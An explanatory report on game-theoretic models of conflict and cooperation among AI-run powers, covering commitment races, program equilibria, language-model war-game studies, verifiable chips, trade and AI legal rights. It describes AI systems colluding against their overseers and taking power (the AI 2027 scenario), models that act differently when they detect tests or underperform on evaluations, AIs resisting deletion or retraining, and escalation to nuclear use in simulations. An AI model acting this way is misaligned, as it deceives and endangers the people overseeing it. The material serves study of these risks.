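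A deal is also harder to reach if the actors don't much mind fighting. Suppose each side values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself. The bargaining range in the original example then shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. Clifton points out that training could produce such spite by accident. If developers keep whichever system scores highest relative to its opponents, a system can succeed by giving up some of its own points to make its opponents lose more. AI that liked taking risks would also be more willing to gamble on war.

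### Commitment races

Being able to make binding commitments can itself cause a war. Without commitments, A and B might settle in the middle of the range, with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. But if A irrevocably binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.69, B gets 0.31 by giving in and 0.3 by fighting, so it gives in. B could do the same by binding itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.49. If both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, they go to war, because their demands add up to 1.18 and there is only 1 to divide. The table lists A's payoff first.

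| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| A binds itself | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.50, 0.30 |

A gains 0.09 by binding itself if B is flexible and loses only 0.01 if B is not. A should therefore bind itself unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that B has already done so, and the same is true for B. The game has two equilibria in which one side binds itself and the other gives in, but the players can't work out from the game which side should give in. In the remaining equilibrium, each binds itself with probability 0.9, so they go to war 81 per cent of the time.

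A driver in a game of chicken might win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019) that the danger of such commitments could be greater among actors that are good at predicting one another. An actor that studies its rival first may discover that the rival has already bound itself, and then its best choice is to give in. An actor that commits without looking avoids this, so each side has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has worked out which commitments are wise.

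Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that actors gain from the race only if their rivals give in. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10 and get nothing if they fail. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player is committed to taking $6. Yudkowsky advises accepting with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so the commitment gains them nothing. If the two players honestly disagree about what is fair, they will sometimes end up with nothing, but neither can profit by exaggerating.

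This is a good policy against an opponent who anticipates it, but it doesn't help against one that committed before considering how others would respond, which is what Kokotajlo feared. Clifton likewise thinks that neither transparency nor credibility removes the problem, because actors will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to. One partial remedy is to make commitments conditional. For example, each side could promise in advance to try a specified second round of bargaining before fighting if their demands clash. Another is for the people who oversee early AI systems to discourage hasty commitments.

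### How decisive is force?

Fearon's model explains why a war might start, but not how long several powers can coexist. The economist Jack Hirshleifer addressed that question in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995). His rivals make no treaties and have no authority above them. Each divides its resources between producing things and fighting over resources, and a contest function determines how much each one holds:

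A's share / B's share = (A's forces / B's forces)^m

The exponent m measures how decisive force is. If A has 60 per cent of the forces and m is 0.5, the two sides split the resources about 1.22 to 1 (the square root of 60/40), so A gets about 55 per cent. If m is 2, A gets about 69 per cent.

These shares affect the next round because each side builds its forces from its resources. The table shows what happens to A's share if both sides always devote the same proportion of their resources to fighting.

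| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's initial share of forces | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's resources after one round | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| After two rounds | 53% | 60% | 84% |
| After three rounds | 51% | 60% | 96% |

Several powers can last when force is not very decisive, because the weaker side recovers. If force is very decisive, a modest advantage grows until one power has nearly everything. Hirshleifer found that a balance lasts only if m, the decisiveness of force, is below 1 and every rival keeps enough income to survive.

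Tanks and aircraft made force much more decisive in the Second World War than it had been amid the trenches and machine guns of the western front in the First. Nobody knows the value of m, the decisiveness of force, for a world with advanced AI. Nuclear arsenals that can survive a first strike keep m low, since a power with 60 per cent of the warheads can't safely take much from one with 40 per cent. AI that could find submarines or stop missiles would raise m.

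A lasting balance can still be very wasteful. In Hirshleifer's model, two equal rivals each spend a fraction m/(2 − m) of their resources on fighting, where m measures how decisive an advantage in fighting effort is. The fraction is a third when m is 0.5 and 82 per cent when m is 0.9. Some of this could go to deterrence, without any battles. The rivals in the model can't agree to disarm, so it probably overstates the waste among powers that can make and verify agreements.

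### Two powers or many?

The waste grows with the number of rivals. When m is 0.5, ten equal powers each spend 47 per cent of their resources on fighting, compared with 33 per cent for two. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more wars, and political scientists have long disagreed about whether a system of two powers is more stable than one of many.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that two dominant powers watch each other constantly and don't depend on allies, so they are less likely to misjudge a threat. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, published the same year, that a system with more powers is more stable. Two powers form only one pair, but five form ten, so each of the five has more possible partners and less attention to spare for a quarrel with any one rival.

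AI would weaken both arguments. If AI analysts can watch every rival closely, Waltz's two powers lose their advantage in judging threats, but limited attention also stops restraining powers in a larger group. History can't settle the matter, because the Cold War is the only long rivalry between two nuclear superpowers. A more useful test, based on Fearon's work, is whether adding powers worsens the problems of hidden information and commitment. Adding powers might well worsen both, since each power would have more rivals to assess and more promises to rely on, although several powers could also jointly punish whoever broke a promise.

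### Language models in simulated crises

The theoretical models above describe perfectly rational actors. Several researchers have tested how existing language models behave when they play state leaders in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and a few arms races ended in nuclear strikes.

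In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

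At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

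All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne's rules sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when there was no deadline and lost all four of those games against other models, but with a deadline it escalated much further and won six out of eight. This fits the theory, because a deadline leaves no future in which restraint could be rewarded.

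The models often recognized the danger of escalating. In one game, Claude described both sides as caught in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated sharply. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) also saw models drift toward conflict despite recognizing the risks, though he calls his experiments anecdotal. These results are some evidence that good strategic reasoning doesn't guarantee peace.

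Payne's rules also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and one side's gain was the other's loss, so there was little room for a deal that both would prefer. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that they could only make a move more aggressive.

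Other experiments show how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions stressed winning and did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch at least 93 per cent of the time in every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English trials and in none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning easily.

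Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far more restraint. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, though models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked the same question five times, models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. The researchers did not put the questions to human experts, so the study does not show whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent.

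Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like Payne's provide evidence about language models but not about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat.

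These games are therefore weak evidence of how likely a real nuclear war is, or of what a future superintelligence would do. They are more relevant to governments that use language models as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence those decisions by recommending options. A government would learn most by testing the exact system it plans to use, with the same instructions and documents, and by asking each question many times.

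## Could AI-run powers make agreements that people cannot?

Commitment problems stop governments from making some deals that both sides want. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot be, so AI systems might escape these problems. If two powers each ran on a program the other could read, each could check in advance what the other would do.

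The ability to make binding agreements affects how many powers there would be, as well as whether they would fight. Powers that could bind themselves to any deal would act as one on everything they had agreed about. If they agreed about enough, they would amount to a singleton, much like the treaty system in Bostrom's example.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study this possibility with program games. Each player submits a program that will choose for it, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. In the arms race from the start of this report, each power gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

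Suppose each power submits a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and races otherwise. Both hold back and get 3. A power that submitted anything else would face a racing opponent and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even though the powers meet only once and nobody enforces anything. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the copy-checking program to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

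Tennenholtz also proved a more general result: programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it (restated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). In the arms race that minimum is 1, because a power can always race. Readable programs could therefore enforce an agreement that gives each side 3, but also one that gives A 4 and B 1.5, with A racing half the time while B always holds back. The powers would still have to settle which agreement to make.

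Copy-checking is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program makes both sides race, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Rival governments would be unlikely to submit identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that judges another program by its behaviour instead of its text. FairBot holds back only if it can prove, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will hold back against it. Nobody can exploit FairBot unless those axioms can prove something false. Two FairBots both hold back, even if their designers used different programming languages, and even though each needs a proof about the other. FairBot's main weakness is that it also holds back against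 a program that never races, when it could have raced and taken 5. A variant called PrudentBot races against such programs and still holds back against FairBot and copies of itself.

A program could also predict its opponent by running it. If both programs did this, each would run the other running itself, and so on forever. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that holds back immediately with a small probability, say 10 per cent, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the simulations eventually holds back without running its opponent, and every program in the chain copies it. Against a rival that always raced, the program would hold back a tenth of the time. The rival would average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, less than the 3 it could have had by holding back.

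This method breaks down with three powers, because each simulation may start two more. With the 10 per cent rule, each would start 1.8 more on average, so the number could grow without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program draw a random limit on how deep its simulations can go. Three or more programs can then cooperate in some games even if each draws its own random numbers. If they share one stream of random numbers, they can sustain essentially every agreement that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

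### One match in full

Oesterheld worked out what happens when FairBot meets the simulating program. Let H be the statement "the simulator holds back against FairBot".

1. If H has a proof, FairBot finds it and holds back, because that is its rule.
2. If FairBot holds back, so does the simulator. It either holds back immediately or runs FairBot and copies it.
3. Together, these steps show that if H has a proof, then H is true. They rely only on the code of the two programs, so FairBot's formal system can prove this too.
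4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system able to prove "if H has a proof, then H is true" can also prove H. So H has a proof.
5. FairBot finds the proof and holds back. The simulator also holds back, and each side gets 3.

Step 4 is a valid theorem, although it looks circular. In practice FairBot could check only proofs up to some maximum length, but the result still holds if that limit is high enough. Oesterheld showed that four programs of these kinds all cooperate with one another, with a small adjustment to PrudentBot. Two powers could therefore choose different designs and still trust each other, which copy-checking does not allow.

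### Programs that surprise their designers

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares a suspicious program with a trusting one. The suspicious program, a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, races unless it finds a proof that its opponent will hold back. The trusting program holds back unless it finds a proof that its opponent will race.

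When two suspicious programs meet, each searches for a proof that the other will hold back. By Löb's theorem both searches succeed, so both programs hold back. Two trusting programs each search for a proof that the other will race, and these searches also succeed, so both race. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two suspicious programs would do, and around 95 per cent got it wrong. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they have evidence of cooperation, rather than cooperating until they have evidence of betrayal.

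They conjectured that the suspicious program would exploit the trusting one but could not prove it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for a specific formal system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In the arms race, the suspicious side would get 5 and the trusting side 0. They checked their results with the proof assistant Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. A few other matches remain unsettled, because proving that a program's search will fail may require a longer proof than the search allows.

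These programs are only a few lines long, and experts are still bad at predicting what they will do. Governments would be unwise to rely on intuition to predict how programs that are much larger would treat each other. AI might help with these predictions, since it already does much of the proving in this field.

### Code that is hard to read or easy to change

The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than on written rules. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about what such a network will do may be difficult or impossible. Another power could simulate the network without understanding it, but would need a complete copy, which would reveal some of the owner's most valuable secrets.

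A power could also show its rival one program and run another, or change its program after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both sides can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, and neither picks its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the arms race both sides race.

Testing a system's behaviour doesn't necessarily solve this. A rival might test the system in a thousand invented crises and find that it always holds back, but if the system can tell an invented crisis from a real one, its owner can still train it to race in a real one. Duclaux and colleagues note that evaluators of today's AI models face the same difficulty.

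Partial transparency can still help. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Cooperation rose, with narrow exceptions, as programs got more information about one another. When programs could read each other fully, every sampled population ended up cooperating. The researchers chose the eight programs themselves, so the experiment is better evidence that transparency helps than of how much it would help real AI systems.

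### Language models as players

Early attempts to play these games with real programs went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative program names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness. An error rate of 12 per cent would be alarming in an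 arms treaty, but newer models probably do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. In each of ten independent runs, the agents submitted programs ten times and could read their opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the opponent's coins lowers the opponent's score by more than it raises the taker's.

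The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also used the scores to calculate which types would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium because both games lasted many rounds, so a program could reward or punish its opponent's past moves without reading any code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first submission and much less afterwards. A better test would be a single round with high stakes, in which reading the code is the only way to build trust.

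Glass used strategies written in plain language instead of code. He had Claude Opus 4.6 read nine of them and apply each one to every other and to itself, making 81 decisions. In each, the deciding side could share 60 units equally or keep them all. Sharing only with those who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything scored 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with more than 96 per cent of the decisions.

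The design removes the hardest part of the problem because the same model, Claude, carries out every strategy faithfully, so no player can write one strategy and follow another. When two strategies each share only if the other would, the text allows either both sharing or both taking. Claude chose sharing, so the high score of conditional sharing depends partly on which model was used.

### Building a joint successor

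Two AI systems could merge their goals instead of inspecting each other forever. They would jointly design a new system to pursue a weighted mix of those goals, give it their resources and shut down, so neither would be left to break the deal.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American AI and its Chinese counterpart persuade their governments to end the arms race by replacing both systems with a successor called Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is supposed to be enforcing a peace treaty. The two countries swap their old hardware for tamper-evident hardware that runs only Consensus-1. They do this gradually and at the same pace, so that neither can gain an advantage during the swap. If each replaced 5 per cent of its hardware a month, for example, a country that cheated in any one month would gain very little.

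The governments think they have made peace, but neither AI is loyal to its government, and the treaty is a bargain between two misaligned systems to take power from both countries. Consensus-1 later kills nearly everyone. In the story's other ending, the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in deep space.

The designers of a joint successor would have to be sure that it had the goals they agreed on. This is the alignment problem, with the added risk that one designer hides a loyalty to itself in the new system. Mutual suspicion could make such tricks easier to catch, since each designer would check the other's work. But neither would have a reason to report a feature that served both of them at humanity's expense.

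They would also have to agree on the weights. Suppose the resources near Earth and those far away matter differently to A and B.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| All nearby resources | 70 | 30 |
| All distant resources | 30 | 70 |

A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for everything, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. War is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B. A successor that weighted their goals equally would use the nearby resources for A's goals and the distant ones for B's, which is worth 70 to each. It would do the same with any weight for A between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, it would use everything for A's goals, and B would rather fight.

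A is the stronger side and would probably want more than 70. One standard answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war. Here A would get all the nearby resources and about 19 per cent of the distant ones, for a total of about 76, and B would get about 57. The weights alone can't produce this division. At a weight of exactly 0.7 the successor is indifferent to who gets the distant resources, so the treaty would have to specify the shares as well.

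Merging removes the temptation to break a deal later, but the two sides still have to reach one, and each could gain by exaggerating its strength or how much it wants something.

Such agreements would be harder to make among more powers. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the *AI 2027* scenario by giving the leading American company two strong domestic rivals, each only a month behind. With more parties, some could merge early and use their combined resources against the others.

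The most serious objection is that people might have no part in the deal. A government that relied on its AI to negotiate would need to know whose interests the AI was serving, and it could not learn that from reading the treaty. Duclaux and colleagues worry about a smaller version of this problem in safety methods that use one AI to check another. The transparency that lets AI systems keep promises to each other could also help them conspire against the people overseeing them.

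### Making failed bargaining less costly

Two AI-run powers could still fail to agree, especially if both had already bound themselves to incompatible demands. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) develops a partial remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. This is an agreement, made before bargaining starts, that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the bargaining goes, so the parties don't have to agree on who would have won.

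Suppose two governments, A and B, each send an AI delegate to bargain, and each delegate can insist or yield. The payoffs, with A's listed first, come from an example by Sauerberg and Oesterheld.

| Delegates' choices | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only A's delegate insists | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only B's delegate insists | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
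| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The governments tell their delegates to bargain as they normally would, but change what happens afterwards. If both delegates insist, the governments hold a lottery with an average payoff of −2. With probability 5/12 they suffer the full clash, and otherwise they act as if both had yielded. In the other three cases, B makes a complete concession that is worth 8 to A and nothing to B. B would never choose this by itself, but A then pays B enough to produce the payoffs in the table.

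Reducing only the harm from a clash could backfire. In the equilibrium where both delegates choose at random, each originally insists one time in six and gets 2.67 on average. If a clash lost each delegate 2 instead of 9 and nothing else changed, each would insist two times in five, and the average would fall to 2.2. The agreement avoids this by halving every payoff and then adding 2.5, which keeps the delegates' incentives in the same proportion. They still insist one time in six, and the average rises to 3.83.

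This works only if the delegates bargain as they would have without the agreement, and if both governments can bind themselves to the lottery and the payments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes building a similar safeguard into the delegates' programs. If their original demands clashed, the programs would "renegotiate" and switch to an outcome better for both. For governments that don't trust each other, this may be more realistic than merging, because they need to agree only that a failed negotiation should do less damage.

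### Chips that could verify a promise

All of these agreements depend on knowing which program a rival is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the check into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could confirm, for example, that a country had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or any other details. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret keys that the chip uses to sign such statements, and could also destroy the chip.

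The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. Several states could share control of the rules. A chip could stop working if it missed a regular update, perhaps every three months. A leading country could also let a rival run its best model on sealed chips, which would give the rival permanent, private access but prevent it from copying the model or removing its safeguards. This might reassure a country that feared falling behind.

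The hardware would have to withstand attacks by governments, and every party would have to trust the factories that made it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that hardware used only for verification needs less protection, because its case only has to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open many chips without others finding out.

Even perfect chips could not confirm everything a treaty might cover. They could show how much computation went into a model much more easily than they could show the model's goals. Petrie and colleagues also call it an open problem to test a model's abilities when its developer may have trained it to do badly. A treaty that limited computation would therefore be easier to verify than a successor like Consensus-1.

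Only parts of this system existed when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Some of Nvidia's AI chips could encrypt their work and verify some facts about it, but not yet when several chips worked on the same job, as they do when training a leading model. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would be able to do this, and Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. These features protect a customer's data and models, which is easier than convincing a hostile government that nobody has altered the chip. The understandings that the United States and China announced in late 2026 did not call for hardware of this kind.

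## Would they trade, and what would trade do for the weaker party?

Powers that neither fight nor merge can still trade. The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why an AI-run power might buy from human suppliers even if it could make everything better than they could.

### A power that is better at everything

Suppose an AI power has 1,000 chips and a human country has 1,000 workers. In a day, the AI on one chip can produce 10 units of research or 5 units of maintenance. A worker can produce 1 unit of research or 2 units of maintenance. The AI power needs 500 units of maintenance a day for its data centres, and the human country needs 1,000 for its towns and machines. Beyond that, each wants as much research as it can get.

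| | AI power's research | Human country's research |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 9,000 | 500 |
| With trade | 9,400 | 850 |

Without trade, the AI power uses 100 chips for maintenance and the country uses 500 workers. With trade, the country moves 250 workers from research to maintenance and trades the extra 500 units of maintenance for 600 units of research. The AI power can then use every chip for research. The AI power gives up 2 units of research for each unit of maintenance it produces, while the country gives up only half a unit, so both gain at any exchange rate between those amounts.

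Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an everyday example of comparative advantage in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she does better to pay a slower accountant $300. An AI that can copy itself wouldn't run short of time as a lawyer does, but it might run short of chips or energy.

The theory does not determine how the two sides split the gain. If the AI power bargained the price down from 1.2 units of research to 0.6, the country's gain would fall from 350 units to 50, and the AI power's would rise from 400 to 700.

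Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of how much bargaining ability matters. Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. The employees said beforehand what they wanted, and the models bargained without them. In the run that counted, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran the market three more times for comparison. In two of the four runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was more than 12 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

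The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. A country with weaker AI negotiators might likewise lose a little on every deal for years without realising it. But the market was small and friendly, and nobody could take goods without paying, so the experiment shows how a stronger bargainer might divide the gains, not whether it would choose to trade.

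### When wages are too low to live on

Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on. Suppose an AI power is short of energy and its robots can do a worker's daily job with one kilowatt-hour. It would never pay the worker more than that kilowatt-hour is worth. A diet of 2,000 calories a day contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, and growing the food takes more. The worker would starve without another income, even though the job leaves them better off than having no job.

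Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would break down in this case. They are more hopeful if chips are the scarce resource, because people don't need AI chips to live. The AI could then hire people for any work that would otherwise use up chips, and pay them in energy or vaccine formulas. This could continue however capable the AI became, as long as it had a better use for each additional chip. They suggest that a very capable AI might even solve its own energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. But an AI power that can build reactors can probably also build chip factories, and then land or energy, which people do need, might become scarce again.

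### Who would own the machines?

People whose work is worth little could still live on income from property. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership would then decide nearly everything. Until now, workers have benefited as the rich accumulated capital, because hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, and labor gains value when there are plenty of hammers. Workers would stop benefiting in this way if machines could do all the work themselves.

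Wealth could then become extremely unequal without anyone breaking a law. If two equal fortunes grow at 10 and 5 per cent a year, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after fifty years. Patel expects the descendants of "the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors" to end up controlling all the galaxies. The same could happen between countries. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones.

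Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) highlights the essay's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. It criticises the debate for conflating separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that economic arguments about AI often rely on unstated assumptions that may be false.

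One such assumption is that property law will survive. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks that AI powerful enough to dominate the world is hard to reconcile with stable property rights, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. His objection is strong if the AI, or whoever controls it, could defeat the police and the army, but weaker if several powers remain and each has reasons to uphold the law.

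### When taking pays better than trading

A stronger power does better by seizing a weaker one's resources if those resources, less the cost of taking them, are worth more to it than the future gains from trade. In symbols, seizure pays if

R − C > T

Here R is the value of the resources, C is the cost of taking them, including the risk of failure, and T is what future trade is worth today.

Suppose the weaker power's resources are worth 100, seizing them would cost 30, and trade brings the stronger power 4 a year. If the stronger power values each year's gains 5 per cent less than the previous year's, trade is worth about 80 in total. Seizure is worth only 70 after costs, so the stronger power trades. If better weapons cut the cost of seizure to 10, seizure is worth 90 and it attacks. It also attacks if the cost stays at 30 but new robots replace most of what it used to buy, so that trade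 brings only 1 a year and is worth about 20.

The more property the weaker party owns, the less it depends on wages, but the more there is to seize. Allies can help by increasing what an attacker would lose, which is one way a world of several powers could be safer for weak ones.

Even if the stronger power would gain from seizing what the weaker one has, the weaker one could still secure peace by making concessions, provided that the stronger one could commit to not demanding more later.

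### The comparison with ants

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that humans would trade with ants if they could communicate with them. It responds to people who doubt that AI would trade with humans, and who often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean pipes, guard crops or mend cracks. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also earn a plate of honey by leaving a house when asked. But humans can't explain the offer to them, and ants may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Powerful AI systems could explain an offer to people, and people could remember what they had promised.

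Grace admits that humans may also be worse placed than ants in one respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might remain useful in some niches of the economy for a while.

A larger difference between ants and people is how much a stronger party could gain by robbing them. Ants own almost nothing that humans want, so humans would gain little by robbing them and potentially a lot by hiring them. People own land, power stations and chip factories. Grace is right that weakness doesn't make trade impossible, but people would have much more to lose than ants do.

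An AI might also become able to take over at about the time it stopped needing people. To keep its data centres running after a takeover, it would need either robots that could do the work or people it could force to do it. Trade would already be worth little to it if it had the robots. If it relied on people, it would have a reason to keep them alive, though perhaps not to pay them well.

### Would rights for AIs make peace pay?

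Salib and Goldstein want to make trade more attractive by giving AI systems some legal rights. They consider AI systems that have goals people don't share and could threaten humanity, but wouldn't be sure to win a conflict. Under present law, a company can delete or retrain such a system, which gives the AI a reason to resist and the company a reason to act first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack, because each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does.

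A right not to be deleted might not solve the problem, because anything it gives to the AI comes from humans. Suppose a side that attacks alone gets 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would submit to human control only if it got more than 1,000, and humans would prefer control to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Satisfying both would take more than 4,000, so 3,999 isn't enough.

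Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Courts couldn't enforce a promise not to overthrow humanity, since they might not exist afterwards, but they could enforce ordinary sales. If each sale is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 sales each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or from secretly increasing its power. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves, or a general right to privacy.

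The 1,667 sales are less reassuring than they look, because the model sets an attacker's total at 5,000 however long it has already traded. A real attacker could keep its earlier profits, so past sales would not protect the weaker party unless enough trade was still to come.

Impatience can make attacking better than trading, however many sales would follow. If an actor values each sale 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Salib and Goldstein write that accounting for impatience would simply mean more sales were needed, but in this case more sales would not be enough. If the actor instead values each year 5 per cent less than the last, trade is better only if there are at least 86 sales a year. A busy economy could easily have that many, but the sales must also continue. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation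 depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end. If both could foresee the year when human work would become useless, the AI might attack then, and people would have a reason to attack first.

Even in the best case, peace is only one of two equilibria, because each side still does better by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights to AI early, while it is still too weak to be dangerous. Because people would be giving something up, the grant would be a believable sign that they intend to cooperate.

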